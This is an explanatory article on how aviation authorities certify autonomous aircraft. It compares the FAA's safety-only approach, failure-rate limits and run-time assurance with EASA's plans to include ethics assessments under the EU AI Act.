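# Certifying the ethical compliance of autonomous aircraft

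## How aircraft are certified and what certification leaves to the pilot

In aircraft certification, a government authority checks that an aircraft, the company that flies it and its pilot meet published rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) leads it in the European Union. The rules developed over a century in which nearly every aircraft had a pilot on board. An autonomous aircraft's systems choose and carry out actions in flight without a person approving each one, so they make choices that used to be the pilot's. Some of these are ethical choices about whom or what to put at risk when there is no harmless option.

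Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, gave the magazine Flying the example of an autonomous aircraft that malfunctions, has only limited use of its flight controls and must land at once. It can reach a car park beside a school full of children, a field full of animals, or an empty road. Its designers have given it an ethical policy that ranks harm to people as worst, then harm to animals, then damage to property, so it heads for the road. Real cases would be messier. For example, a school bus might turn onto the road during the descent.

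Few people would dispute Fisher's ranking, but it is much less clear when anyone approving such an aircraft would have checked it.

### The three approvals

In conventional aviation, the authority approves the aircraft, the operator and the pilot separately. It issues a type certificate if the design meets the airworthiness rules, and each aircraft built to that design then needs its own certificate of airworthiness. The authority also examines the procedures, maintenance and staff training of the operator, usually an airline, before issuing an operator certificate. It examines each pilot individually before issuing a licence.

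This structure also applies when the pilot flies the aircraft from the ground. In April 2024 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, completed the basic framework for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft. Such flights need a remote pilot licence, a certificate of airworthiness and an operator certificate modelled on the one for airlines. The operator standards apply from 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*.

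*Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) divides the subject into whether an aircraft is "safe to fly" and whether it is "flown safely". Design rules settle the first, while the second depends on flight procedures and the pilot.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) examines what a pilot's licence tests, in order to work out what software would have to demonstrate in a pilot's place. A candidate must have the physical skill to make the fine adjustments of a landing, be able to read and apply safety notices, and know the restrictions on each class of airspace. Fisher and colleagues add what they call ethical normalisation, a grasp of which rules matter more than others. In their example, a drone is about to crash, and its remote operator can either steer it across a geofence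 (a virtual boundary) into a forbidden but unpopulated area, or respect the boundary and crash among people. A competent operator tells air traffic control and crosses the boundary.

Examiners leave a good deal untested. They assume that a pilot knows passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, will recognise that an unfamiliar sound is bad, wants to stay alive, and would not choose to hurt others. Regulators can take these traits for granted because they are common among adults. Fisher and colleagues point out that in software, someone has to consider and assess them explicitly.

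### One failure in a billion hours

Design approval centres on a rule on system safety. For large aeroplanes in the United States, this is section 25.1309 of the federal regulations, which the FAA revised in August 2024. The FAA lists its accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), as active, and this guidance uses the same severity classes as EASA's.

Under the rule, a failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, the people in it or other people nearby, to which one or more failures or errors contribute. Applicants identify the failure conditions a system could produce, grade each by severity, and show that the more severe ones are correspondingly less likely.

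| Class | Effect on the aeroplane | Effect on people | Upper limit on average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of capability or safety margin | Discomfort for passengers; slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or capability | Distress, possibly injuries; significantly more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
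| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin or capability | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew; a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | Usually loss of the aeroplane | Two or more deaths | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

The probability is an average per flight hour. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur, over the whole life of every aeroplane of the type, by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. The last row is officially called "extremely improbable", meaning that engineers do not expect the event even once in the life of the entire fleet. A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic condition, which is why aircraft carry two or three of each critical system.

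Suppose two independent channels can each move the same control surface, and each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail within the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is well within the limit. This calculation is invalid if one cause can disable both channels, so applicants must also look for shared causes, such as a fire in a common compartment or the same manufacturing fault in both units.

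The limit of one in a billion has a traceable origin, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. British regulators worked it out for Concorde and then for their general airworthiness code:

1. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. They estimated that a tenth of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That gives 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes together.
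3. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions was a convenience. The Concorde standard had limited only the total risk, and regulators found during certification that adding up every hazard was onerous and somewhat impractical. Assuming a round number let engineers assess each condition separately. However, an aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would pass every individual calculation while reaching three times the original target for total risk.

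The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because the service record has been acceptable. It warns that they are not goals for the accident rate, and that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the rule if experience shows that the failure happens.

The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error. If the crew can recognise a warning and respond without being overloaded, the safety analysis may assume that they do so. The calculation therefore relies at several points on a competent crew whose success is treated as certain. The severity classes also depend on the crew, because a major condition differs from a hazardous one partly in how much work the crew can still handle. Without a crew, the applicant loses both the credit for human action and part of the basis for classifying severity.

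### Software without a failure rate

Engineers can estimate beforehand how often a part such as a pump will wear out or break at random, but they cannot do this for a programming mistake, which is present in every copy of the software from the first flight and takes effect whenever the triggering inputs occur. They can test every case in a simple system, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex one, because nobody can list all its states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run.

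Developers therefore offer a different kind of evidence, which the FAA calls development assurance. They show that they identified the requirements, checked that these were complete and correct, built the system to meet them, and looked for mistakes throughout. This work must be more rigorous when a malfunction could do more harm.

The main standard for software is DO-178C, from RTCA, a partnership of US industry and government. Fisher and colleagues describe compliance with it as the primary means of getting software approved for civil aviation, and the FAA's 2024 guidance still directs applicants to DO-178. The standard has five levels that follow the severity classes. Level A is for software whose malfunction could cause a catastrophic failure condition, Level B a hazardous one, Level C a major one, and Level D a minor one, while Level E is for software with no bearing on safety. Level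 A work is very expensive, and Patchett and colleagues describe how designers reduce the burden through the system's architecture, for example by building the same function several times in different ways and keeping the versions physically apart, so that less depends on any one of them.

The levels determine how much effort goes into showing that software meets its requirements. A Level A landing program will very dependably follow its rule for choosing where to land, even if that rule is bad.

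### Why the rules emphasise reliability

Certification emphasizes reliability partly because engineers can count failures. They can work out failure rates for parts such as pumps and sensors from service records, but nobody keeps a comparable record of good and bad judgement per flight hour.

The mission statements of the FAA and EASA do not cover the moral quality of decisions in flight. The FAA's mission, as Fisher and colleagues quote it, is to provide "the safest, most efficient aerospace system in the world". EASA's begins with a high common level of safety for EU citizens, and the agency also has duties towards the environment and the internal market.

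For autonomous aircraft, the most important gap in certification comes from an old division of labour. The machine had to work, and the pilot had to exercise judgement and could lawfully depart from the rules in an emergency. Fisher and colleagues observe that designers and regulators assume any trained pilot will behave professionally, yet no system requirement spells out what that involves. Leaving this unwritten was sensible with a professional in the cockpit. When software replaces the pilot, its developers have no written account of the conduct they are supposed to reproduce.

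Standard failure analyses are little help in assessing the decisions a pilot used to make, because those decisions were never part of certifying an aircraft with a crew. According to Patchett and colleagues, a typical analysis covers three possibilities: a system performs a function when it should not, fails to perform one when it should, or performs one incorrectly.

### A reliable aircraft that chooses badly

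Reliability and safety overlap in everyday speech but should be kept separate in this debate. For certification, reliability means that a system consistently meets its requirements. Fisher and colleagues extend the term to include making good decisions in all situations, but set aside what a good decision is. Safety in its plain sense is the absence of danger. Since nobody can achieve that, aviation works with an acceptable level of safety, at which society tolerates the likelihood and consequences of harm.

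Responsibility is the job of seeing that something goes well, and a person holds it before anything has happened. For example, the pilot in command is responsible for the safe operation of the flight. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain a decision and bear the consequences. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm, and an operator can owe compensation even if none of its staff did anything wrong. An aircraft is ethically compliant if its choices meet stated ethical requirements, such as putting people before property. Compliance depends on someone having stated a requirement, although an aircraft can behave well or badly without one.

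Suppose that the flight-control fault in Fisher's forced landing is one the designers foresaw. They graded it as hazardous and expected it once in 20 million hours, which is within the limit. The backup system takes over as designed. The landing software, written to Level A, surveys the ground and picks the longest flat surface within reach, as its requirement specifies. That surface is the car park beside the school, and the aircraft touches down within a metre of its aiming point. The aircraft has met every failure target, but its software has selected the worst of the three sites.

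A defender of the present rules could fairly reply that an engineer can treat "lands beside a full school with an empty road in reach" as a catastrophic failure condition and design it out. The FAA counts a mistake in the requirements as an error, errors can contribute to failure conditions, and the effects that matter include effects on people outside the aircraft. The FAA's own examples of such people, though, are ground crew, not people who live under the flight path. The reply works for this pair of sites because deaths are already at the top of the severity table.

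The table helps much less with other pairs. It gives no guidance on the choice between the animals and the road, in which nobody need die. It also does not separate a site where two people would probably die from one where two hundred would, because both outcomes are classed as catastrophic and that class has no upper limit. It does not distinguish passengers who accepted a risk from bystanders who did not. Engineers who want the aircraft to handle such choices well need a requirement from another source.

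Luuk van Dijk, the founder of Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight control systems for autonomous air taxis, told Flying magazine that no system should have to choose whom to kill every time it lands, and that human pilots rarely get to weigh two bad options either. He would have the machine keep a plan ready throughout the flight. That would probably make dilemmas rarer, but preparing a plan still involves ranking landing sites, and somebody has to decide the criteria.

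Several researchers have criticised certification for leaving such matters out. Fisher and colleagues found autonomy "conspicuously absent" from most existing standards, along with the ethical issues it raises. The recent exceptions they found were BS 8611, a guide to identifying and reducing ethical harm from robots that the British Standards Institution published in 2016, and a series of standards on ethics and transparency that the engineers' association IEEE was drafting. These standards cover robots and autonomous systems in general, and an aircraft's type certificate does not depend on them.

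The criticism is sharper in work on cars. *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, by Kusnirakova and Buhnova, argues that current certificates are too narrow because they neglect the ethical behaviour of the software. Kusnirakova and Buhnova searched for standards on automated driving from 2016 to 2022, found 27 relevant documents, and assessed those they could analyse on five points, one of which was attention to ethics. Proposals for reforming certification, they write, address only safety and security. They reason that human drivers apply basic morality themselves, so a system that replaces the driver has to take on some of that obligation. In their view, this covers not only fatal dilemmas but also acts such as warning other road users of a danger they cannot yet see.

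The argument about the missing human applies to aircraft with little change, though it may be less urgent for them than for cars. Van Dijk thinks a choice of whom to kill arises more naturally on the road than in the air. Jonathan Lovegren, head of autonomy at the air taxi company Wisk Aero, points out that aircraft operate largely among professionals, whereas a car may meet a child chasing a football.

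### How much the aircraft decides

An aircraft's exposure to this gap depends on how many of the pilot's choices its software makes. EASA (2026) sorts AI in aviation by the relation between the system and the person using it. Level 0 covers software that gathers and analyses information with no link to any decision. The higher levels are easiest to follow in the forced landing:

- **Level 1 AI** assists a person. It might highlight the empty road on a display, and the pilot would choose.
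- **Level 2 AI** makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight. It might turn towards the road by itself while a person watches and can overrule it.
- **Level 3 AI** acts with little or no real-time human involvement. The software picks the site.

The old division of labour is intact at Level 1, but at Level 2 it holds only if the person has enough time and information to step in. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Patchett and colleagues explain why for remote pilots, who may struggle to recognise a problem from the ground, let alone solve it quickly, and who can do nothing once the radio link fails. The aircraft then has to make decisions without the pilot, whatever its official level.

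EASA has developed its guidance roughly in order of level. The 2024 issue of its concept paper covered Levels 1 and 2, and a proposed third issue followed in June 2026. For advanced automation, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for the decision or action, but it offers this as a question for early discussion and does not propose an answer.

In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule, Part 108, that would reduce the role of a pilot's approval in routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal, as quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), describes the pilot's role as shrinking while the industry relies more on technology, partly because a drone carries no responsible person on board. According to DroneXL, a supervisor would replace the pilot and make sure that the automation works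 properly.

The other two approvals would change as well. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* describes a move away from certifying individual remote pilots, with the operating company taking primary responsibility for having qualified people on every mission. According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, manufacturers would show compliance through industry consensus standards and receive an "airworthiness acceptance" instead of a traditional certificate. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the final rule was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline. If the rule keeps its proposed form, these flights will no longer require the individual licence that served as evidence of a pilot's judgement.

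## The case for certifying safety and nothing more

One response to the loss of the pilot's judgement is to leave such judgement out of aircraft approval and have aviation authorities certify only that an autonomous aircraft is safe. The FAA comes closest to holding this position officially.

### What the FAA leaves out and what it lets back in

The main text is the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a 31-page plan from July 2024 for approving aircraft systems that contain AI. In its summary, the FAA puts the ethical use of AI "outside the scope of this roadmap". On the same page, it wants AI development to centre on safety while "ensuring ethical considerations, particularly those that may affect safety, are addressed". The word "particularly" gives priority to ethical matters that affect safety but does not exclude the others. Read literally, the FAA wants somebody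 to address ethics in general but does not say how.

The body of the document restates the principle more narrowly, as addressing safety within the regulatory framework, and adds that the societal aspects of AI are outside the FAA's authority. It gives one example where the two overlap, a system that monitors pilots' health and might work better for some ethnic groups than for others because of biased training data. The FAA treats this as a safety matter, so the designer must show that the system does its job for all pilots "without unfair advantages". Bias therefore matters for certification when it stops a system from working. It would presumably not matter if a route planner always sent noisy drones over the same poor district without making flights less safe.

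The FAA limits itself to safety for a legal reason. Trung Pham, its chief scientist for AI, wrote in slides for an advisory committee that the agency "only has authority to regulate Safety" (Pham, 2024, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). At the time, the wider questions were covered elsewhere in government. The FAA wrote its roadmap under Executive Order 14110, whose principles, as Pham listed them, included civil rights and privacy. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so it is now less clear who is supposed to deal with the questions the FAA leaves out.

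### "Avoid personification"

One of the roadmap's seven principles is to treat AI as an algorithm or computer and not as a human. The FAA gives two reasons. The first is that when software takes over a task from a person, responsibility for the task shifts from the operator to the system's designer, and talking about the software as if it were a person obscures that shift. The designer has to set out which responsibilities belong to people and which requirements apply to the system, and the designer and the AI developer must then meet those requirements. The AI itself "is not accountable for anything", even where it controls part of the flight. Its designer and maintainer are accountable, unless the law assigns that responsibility elsewhere.

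The second reason is that a pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague may expect it to go wrong in the ways a colleague would. Its malfunctions are different, and the pilot cannot reason or negotiate with it. The FAA therefore holds that AI cannot be a copilot, although it can perform autopilot functions. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) also advises against the words "teaming" and "assistant". Its European counterpart, however, includes human-AI teaming among the early stages of its plan, according to AIN's *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*.

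This principle changes which ethical questions an examiner can usefully ask about an aircraft. If the software is a tool, the examiner can ask what the designer required of it and whether it does that, but there is no point in asking whether it has good intentions. The moral responsibility then falls on the designer. An engineer who writes a rule for choosing landing sites has made a decision about other people's risk and, by the FAA's own account, is answerable for it.

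### Why a narrow test may be the better one

Supporters can argue that safety is itself an ethical value, and the one that aviation knows how to measure. Few moral aims have wider support than preventing deaths. An applicant can fail to meet the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and accident records can later show that the authority was wrong to approve an aircraft.

They can also argue that vague criteria weaken strict ones. Suppose a rule required an aircraft to show "due regard for people on the ground". One company might submit ten thousand simulated landings and another might submit an essay by a consultant, and the authority would have little basis for rejecting either. Its engineers would spend time on that argument instead of on fault analysis. The FAA has made a related point about terminology. In its 2025 framework, the FAA considers "autonomous aircraft"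 too broad a term for setting requirements, because designers automate particular tasks and not the aircraft as a whole. It sorts automated tasks into four categories:

| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
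| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

The worry about weakening strict criteria is more pressing because they are already hard to apply to AI. In conventional software, engineers can trace each part of the design back to a requirement. The FAA concedes that they cannot do this when a system has learned its task from data, since a neural network may contain thousands of numerical weights that nobody can match to requirements. In 2024 the agency thought that internationally agreed methods for the most critical of these systems might be possible in three to five years. That estimate covered only "learned" AI, which developers freeze before it flies; software that keeps learning in service was a lower priority and further off. An authority that cannot yet confirm that a network recognises a runway has good reason to postpone harder questions. This argument only supports delay, though, and will no longer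 apply once the methods exist.

A third argument is that existing rules already assign the duties. Under the FAA framework, the manufacturer must produce systems that perform their intended function, the pilot must conduct the flight safely, and a certificated operator must support the pilot. Someone must also take responsibility for the entire aircraft system, including ground stations and outside services. An ethical approval could blur these duties, because a manufacturer might defend a bad outcome by saying the authority had approved the aircraft's ethics.

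This third argument is weaker than it looks because the list of duties still relies on a pilot. The FAA acknowledges in the same document that pilots handle situations designers and operators did not anticipate, and that this becomes difficult or impossible once a task is autonomous. The duty then passes to the designer, who did not anticipate the situation.

### Run-time assurance

There is also a technique that suits the safety-only position well. In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted function in flight and switches to a simple, verified backup if something goes wrong. Rivera and Dietrich (2020), in *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, present it as one way round a problem with testing. Current standards require developers to verify every output of flight-critical software, which is impossible if nobody can predict the outputs. Their example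 is an aircraft that uses computer vision to land on unprepared ground:

1. **Monitor.** A much simpler program checks the vision system's performance and commands against fixed limits.
2. **Trigger.** The vision system fails and cannot verify that the ground ahead is safe. The monitor detects this.
3. **Switch.** The monitor takes control away from the vision system, without waiting for a pilot to notice.
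4. **Backup.** A less adaptable but more predictable mode takes over. It follows instrument procedures and navigation aids to a known runway or helipad.

Invented numbers can illustrate the gain. Suppose the vision system makes a potentially fatal mistake once in 1,000 flight hours, which is far too often for it to be certified by itself. If the monitor and backup together let through only one such mistake in a million, the combined rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit for catastrophic failures. The developer can concentrate the most demanding evidence on the monitor and backup, which are simple. As with any duplicated channels, the calculation is invalid if a shared cause can make both fail, so fog that blinds the camera must not also blind the monitor.

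The run-time assurance monitor stops a bad landing that crosses a limit, whether the cause was a coding mistake, an unusual image or a badly chosen ranking of sites. It does not need an explanation of why the vision system selected a particular field.

The industry standard for the method is ASTM F3269, but the FAA still listed it as a research topic in 2024. The agency wanted to know whether the designers had built the monitor's model of acceptable behaviour correctly, how confident anyone can be in the backup, and why the backup is not the primary system if it guarantees safety. On the last question, the example from Rivera and Dietrich suggests that the backup is dependable because it does less and can only go to known places.

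This method cannot resolve every emergency on its own. In Fisher's forced landing, no known runway is within reach, and the aircraft must choose between a car park, a field and a road. A monitor could rule out the car park if someone had set a limit on landing near people, but it would have no safe backup to switch to, and other software would have to rank the field and the road.

### A certified system that chooses an airport

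Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, is already certified. Once active, it takes full control, picks an airport, informs air traffic control and lands. According to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, it won the Collier Trophy, a major US aviation prize, for 2020 as the first certified autonomous system of its kind.

Choosing an airport is a mild version of Fisher's problem. The nearest airport gets a sick pilot to hospital soonest, while one further away may have a longer runway or better weather. Any rule for choosing must weigh these against each other, and the result affects the passengers and the people under the flight path. Yet the FAA's equipment rules treat a system that makes this choice like any other. The applicant must show that the system performs its intended function and that its failures are rare or harmless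 enough, but need not justify on moral grounds how it ranks airports.

Garmin's Autoland had its first confirmed emergency use on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. Flying's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* recounts that the system activated automatically, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there safely. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* initially reported that the pilot was incapacitated, which AVweb later corrected. Both pilots were conscious and put on oxygen masks. After some initial confusion, they left the system engaged because the flying conditions were complex.

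The landing is good evidence that Autoland works outside tests, but poor evidence about how well it chooses an airport. The aircraft was already flying from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. Autoland selected the pilots' own destination, with two people watching who could have disengaged it. Its task is also easier than that of the software in Fisher's case, since every site it considers is an airport.

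### What has approval in late 2026

The aircraft furthest along is EHang's EH216-S, a Chinese two-seat electric aircraft that carries passengers without a pilot. It has type, production and airworthiness certificates from the Chinese authority, and in 2025 the company's joint venture in Hefei received an operating certificate. These are the conventional approvals, except that there is no pilot to license. The company had completed over 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei by September 2026, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (Yan, 2026).

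EHang's safety certificates have not been enough to open a public service. The company still needs final permission to sell tickets, and its chief executive said in August that this had been delayed after a serious accident in late June involving a light sport aircraft with a pilot on board. The accident had no direct connection with EHang, according to *Commercial Approval Delayed, EHang Withdraws Full-Year Revenue Guidance* (Wu, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report. *EHang Aktie*, a German analysis for investors, reports that regular paid flights were still behind schedule in late November. The delay shows that a complete set of safety certificates may not settle whether the public gets to fly. It does not show that regulators want an ethical test, because it came from general caution about safety.

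No American equivalent is as close. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, the chair of the House aviation subcommittee said that no electric vertical take-off aircraft yet had a US type certificate, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

The leading US projects add automation to existing aircraft. Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is automating the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo aircraft. In April 2026 it announced that the FAA had accepted its certification plans and its proposed ways of showing compliance. The company's first product is an autopilot that handles everything from engine start to landing with a pilot in the cockpit. In October its chief executive expected this to be approved in 18 to 24 months and thought certifying the next stage, with the pilot on the ground, could take at least three years, according to UA.News' *Reliable Robotics raises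 $115 million, surpasses $1 billion valuation*.

Joby Aviation has flown an automated Caravan 5,148 kilometres across the United States in stages. Case's *‘First’ trans-USA autonomous flight* reports that a safety pilot sat on board without touching the controls while a second pilot supervised from the ground. A person remains in charge in both projects, so neither company needs FAA approval yet for an aircraft that nobody supervises.

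### US policy since the roadmap

The FAA's roadmap scheduled a draft policy statement and a draft memo on AI for late 2024, and papers on particular uses for early 2026. The clearest successor so far is the automation framework of September 2025. Head (2025), reporting on a preview of it, noted that the agency does not assume that full autonomy is inevitable or that automation is always safer. The FAA's page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, so the promised papers may be finished, delayed or abandoned. In June 2026 the FAA and its European counterpart agreed to align their approval of new aviation technologies and to speed up the introduction of automated flight decks. Ethics is not among the topics Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*.

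*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies Overarching Properties, an approach the FAA had singled out in its roadmap, to AI that lines an aircraft up with a runway. Developers using this approach argue that the behaviour they specified is the behaviour people want (intent), that the system does what they specified (correctness), and that nothing else in it causes unacceptable harm (innocuity).

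### Whether a ranking of landing sites can be a safety requirement

The main objection to certifying only safety is that somebody has to rank the landing sites, and a ranking is a value judgement whatever it is called. The FAA's 2025 framework makes this judgement hard to avoid because it requires autonomous automation to identify and carry out "appropriate behaviors" in all possible operating conditions. Engineers cannot test for that until someone has decided which behaviors are appropriate, and for an aircraft above a town, that decision includes who may get hurt.

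Defenders can reply that such rankings are easy to write as safety requirements. Engineers can trace, test and assure a rule such as "Select the reachable site with the fewest expected deaths" like any other. The intent property even includes a check that the rule is the one people want. Aviation has also been turning values into engineering categories for decades. The severity classes rank deaths above damage, and the FAA expects more safety from scheduled airliners than from drones because it believes society does. For example, the FAA suggests that Level D, the second-lowest level of software rigour, may be appropriate for a system whose failure could make a small drone lose control.

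The reply shows that a ranking can go through the existing process, but not that the process can choose the ranking. An aircraft with two people on board might have two sites within reach. At the first, the occupants will be unhurt, but there is a 1% chance of hitting a crowd and killing 50 people, or 0.5 expected deaths. At the second, nobody on the ground is at risk, but there is a 30% chance that both occupants die, or 0.6 expected deaths. A rule that minimises expected deaths selects the first site, while a rule that gives priority to bystanders selects the second. Both rules are safety requirements that developers could implement to the highest standard, and the severity table does not favour either.

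The safety-only position therefore correctly describes what certification can check, but it cannot keep value judgements out of an approval. It mostly determines where people make them. The FAA currently works out criteria for AI project by project, in "issue papers" that it negotiates with each applicant. According to Holland & Knight, manufacturers' executives complained at the December 2025 hearing that type certification lacks transparency. If a company and the agency settled a ranking of landing sites in this way, the people living under the flight path would have no part in the decision.

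## The case for making ethics part of aircraft approval

EASA's plans for approving aviation systems that contain AI include ethics, whereas the FAA's do not. EASA would require companies to assess a system's ethical effects as well as its safety and its security against attack. In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA argues that AI is trustworthy only if people respect widely shared ethical values when developing and using it. The agency expects this approach to strengthen public trust and give European companies a competitive advantage.

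Supporters can also argue that approval is the right time to examine ethical compliance, because the company has to provide evidence to get a certificate and changing the design is still fairly cheap. Once hundreds of aircraft are in service, an authority that objects to how they treat people has to order changes to a whole fleet.

### How the AI Act reaches aircraft

The EU's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. Its most demanding duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a medical device. Waller, in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a set of slides for EASA, gives three of the Act's articles as the starting point for the agency's work on ethics:

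- **Article 9** requires developers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- **Article 10** requires them to examine their data for biases that could endanger people, harm their rights or lead to discrimination.
- **Article 14** requires human oversight by people who are aware that they may come to rely on the system too much.

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly to aircraft. An annex to the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Manufacturers of products covered by Section A, such as toys and lifts, must meet the high-risk requirements directly. Aviation law is in Section B, where the Act leaves the matter to the sector's own rules. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future detailed rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft must take the high-risk requirements into account. Authorities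 will therefore check an aircraft against aviation rules that reflect the Act. Because "take into account" is looser than "apply", the drafters of those rules have some freedom over how much of Article 9's provisions on fundamental rights to keep.

The EU has since delayed the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Council adopted the change on 29 June (Pala, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, 2026), and it took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The second date covers only products in Section A (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Neither date starts a duty for aircraft manufacturers, whose duties depend on the aviation rules.

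### From roadmap to proposed rules

EASA has worked towards those rules in a series of texts, starting with systems that assist people and moving on to systems that act without them.

| Date | Text | AI covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Roadmap 2.0 | Levels 1 to 3, in outline | Plan |
| March 2024 | Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance |
| November 2025 | Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | Levels 1 and 2 | Proposed rules |
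| June 2026 | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3 | Draft guidance |

In the roadmap, EASA listed how to bring ethics into its oversight as an open question. It also divided its framework into four parts. Every applicant must complete all of the first part, trustworthiness analysis, which consists of a description of the AI and assessments of its safety, security and ethics. The other three cover assurance of the AI itself, human factors, and ways to reduce any remaining risk. The work they require depends on how critical the system is and how much it does by itself.

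Issue 2 of the Concept Paper is guidance, but EASA can refer to it in a certification review item, a document in which the agency records what it expects from a particular applicant. By 2023 the agency was applying its earlier AI guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for features that existing rules do not cover.

With NPA 2025-07, EASA began turning the guidance into detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act. These specifications are generic. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would insert them into the rules for each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace, a news site on drone traffic. EASA's list of affected rules goes well beyond aircraft design and includes those on pilots' licences, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and ground handling.

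Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. The association sees no reason to accept less control over a system just because it is labelled AI.

EASA (2026) describes the June draft as the last Concept Paper in its roadmap. The draft covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA's consultation page still has only the proposed version.

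### What an applicant must show

The ethics-based assessment comes from a checklist that was never meant to be compulsory. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- control and supervision by people
- safety, and robustness against errors and attacks
- respect for privacy and careful handling of data
- transparency about how the system works
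- fair treatment of different groups of people
- attention to effects on society and the environment
- accountability for the results

A year later the group turned its guidelines into a list of questions, which *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes as a voluntary self-assessment tool. The AI Act encourages companies to adopt further requirements based on the guidelines but does not oblige them to. EASA adapted the list for aviation and made the assessment an objective for every applicant whose system uses machine learning.

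In Issue 2, EASA numbers its ethics objectives from ET-01 to ET-08. ET-01 is the duty to carry out the assessment. The other seven say what it must cover:

| Objective | What the applicant must do | Evidence EASA expects |
|---|---|---|
| ET-02 | Ensure that the system does not create overreliance, emotional attachment or addictive behaviour, or manipulate its users | Tests showing that users can still oversee it |
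| ET-03 | Comply with data protection law | A record or a data protection impact assessment |
| ET-04 | Avoid unfair bias that could reduce performance or safety | A policy, procedures or controls that make developers aware of bias |
| ET-05 | Tell users that they are dealing with AI and whether it records their personal data | Clear information in the manual or the system |
| ET-06 | Analyse harm to the environment and human health over the system's whole life | An analysis of energy use, emissions, noise, extra traffic and effects on health, with measures to reduce harm |
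| ET-07 | Identify the new skills users need | A comparison of old and new working practice, then training and mentoring on the job |
| ET-08 | Assess whether users will lose existing skills | A training needs analysis, regular practice and tests of proficiency |

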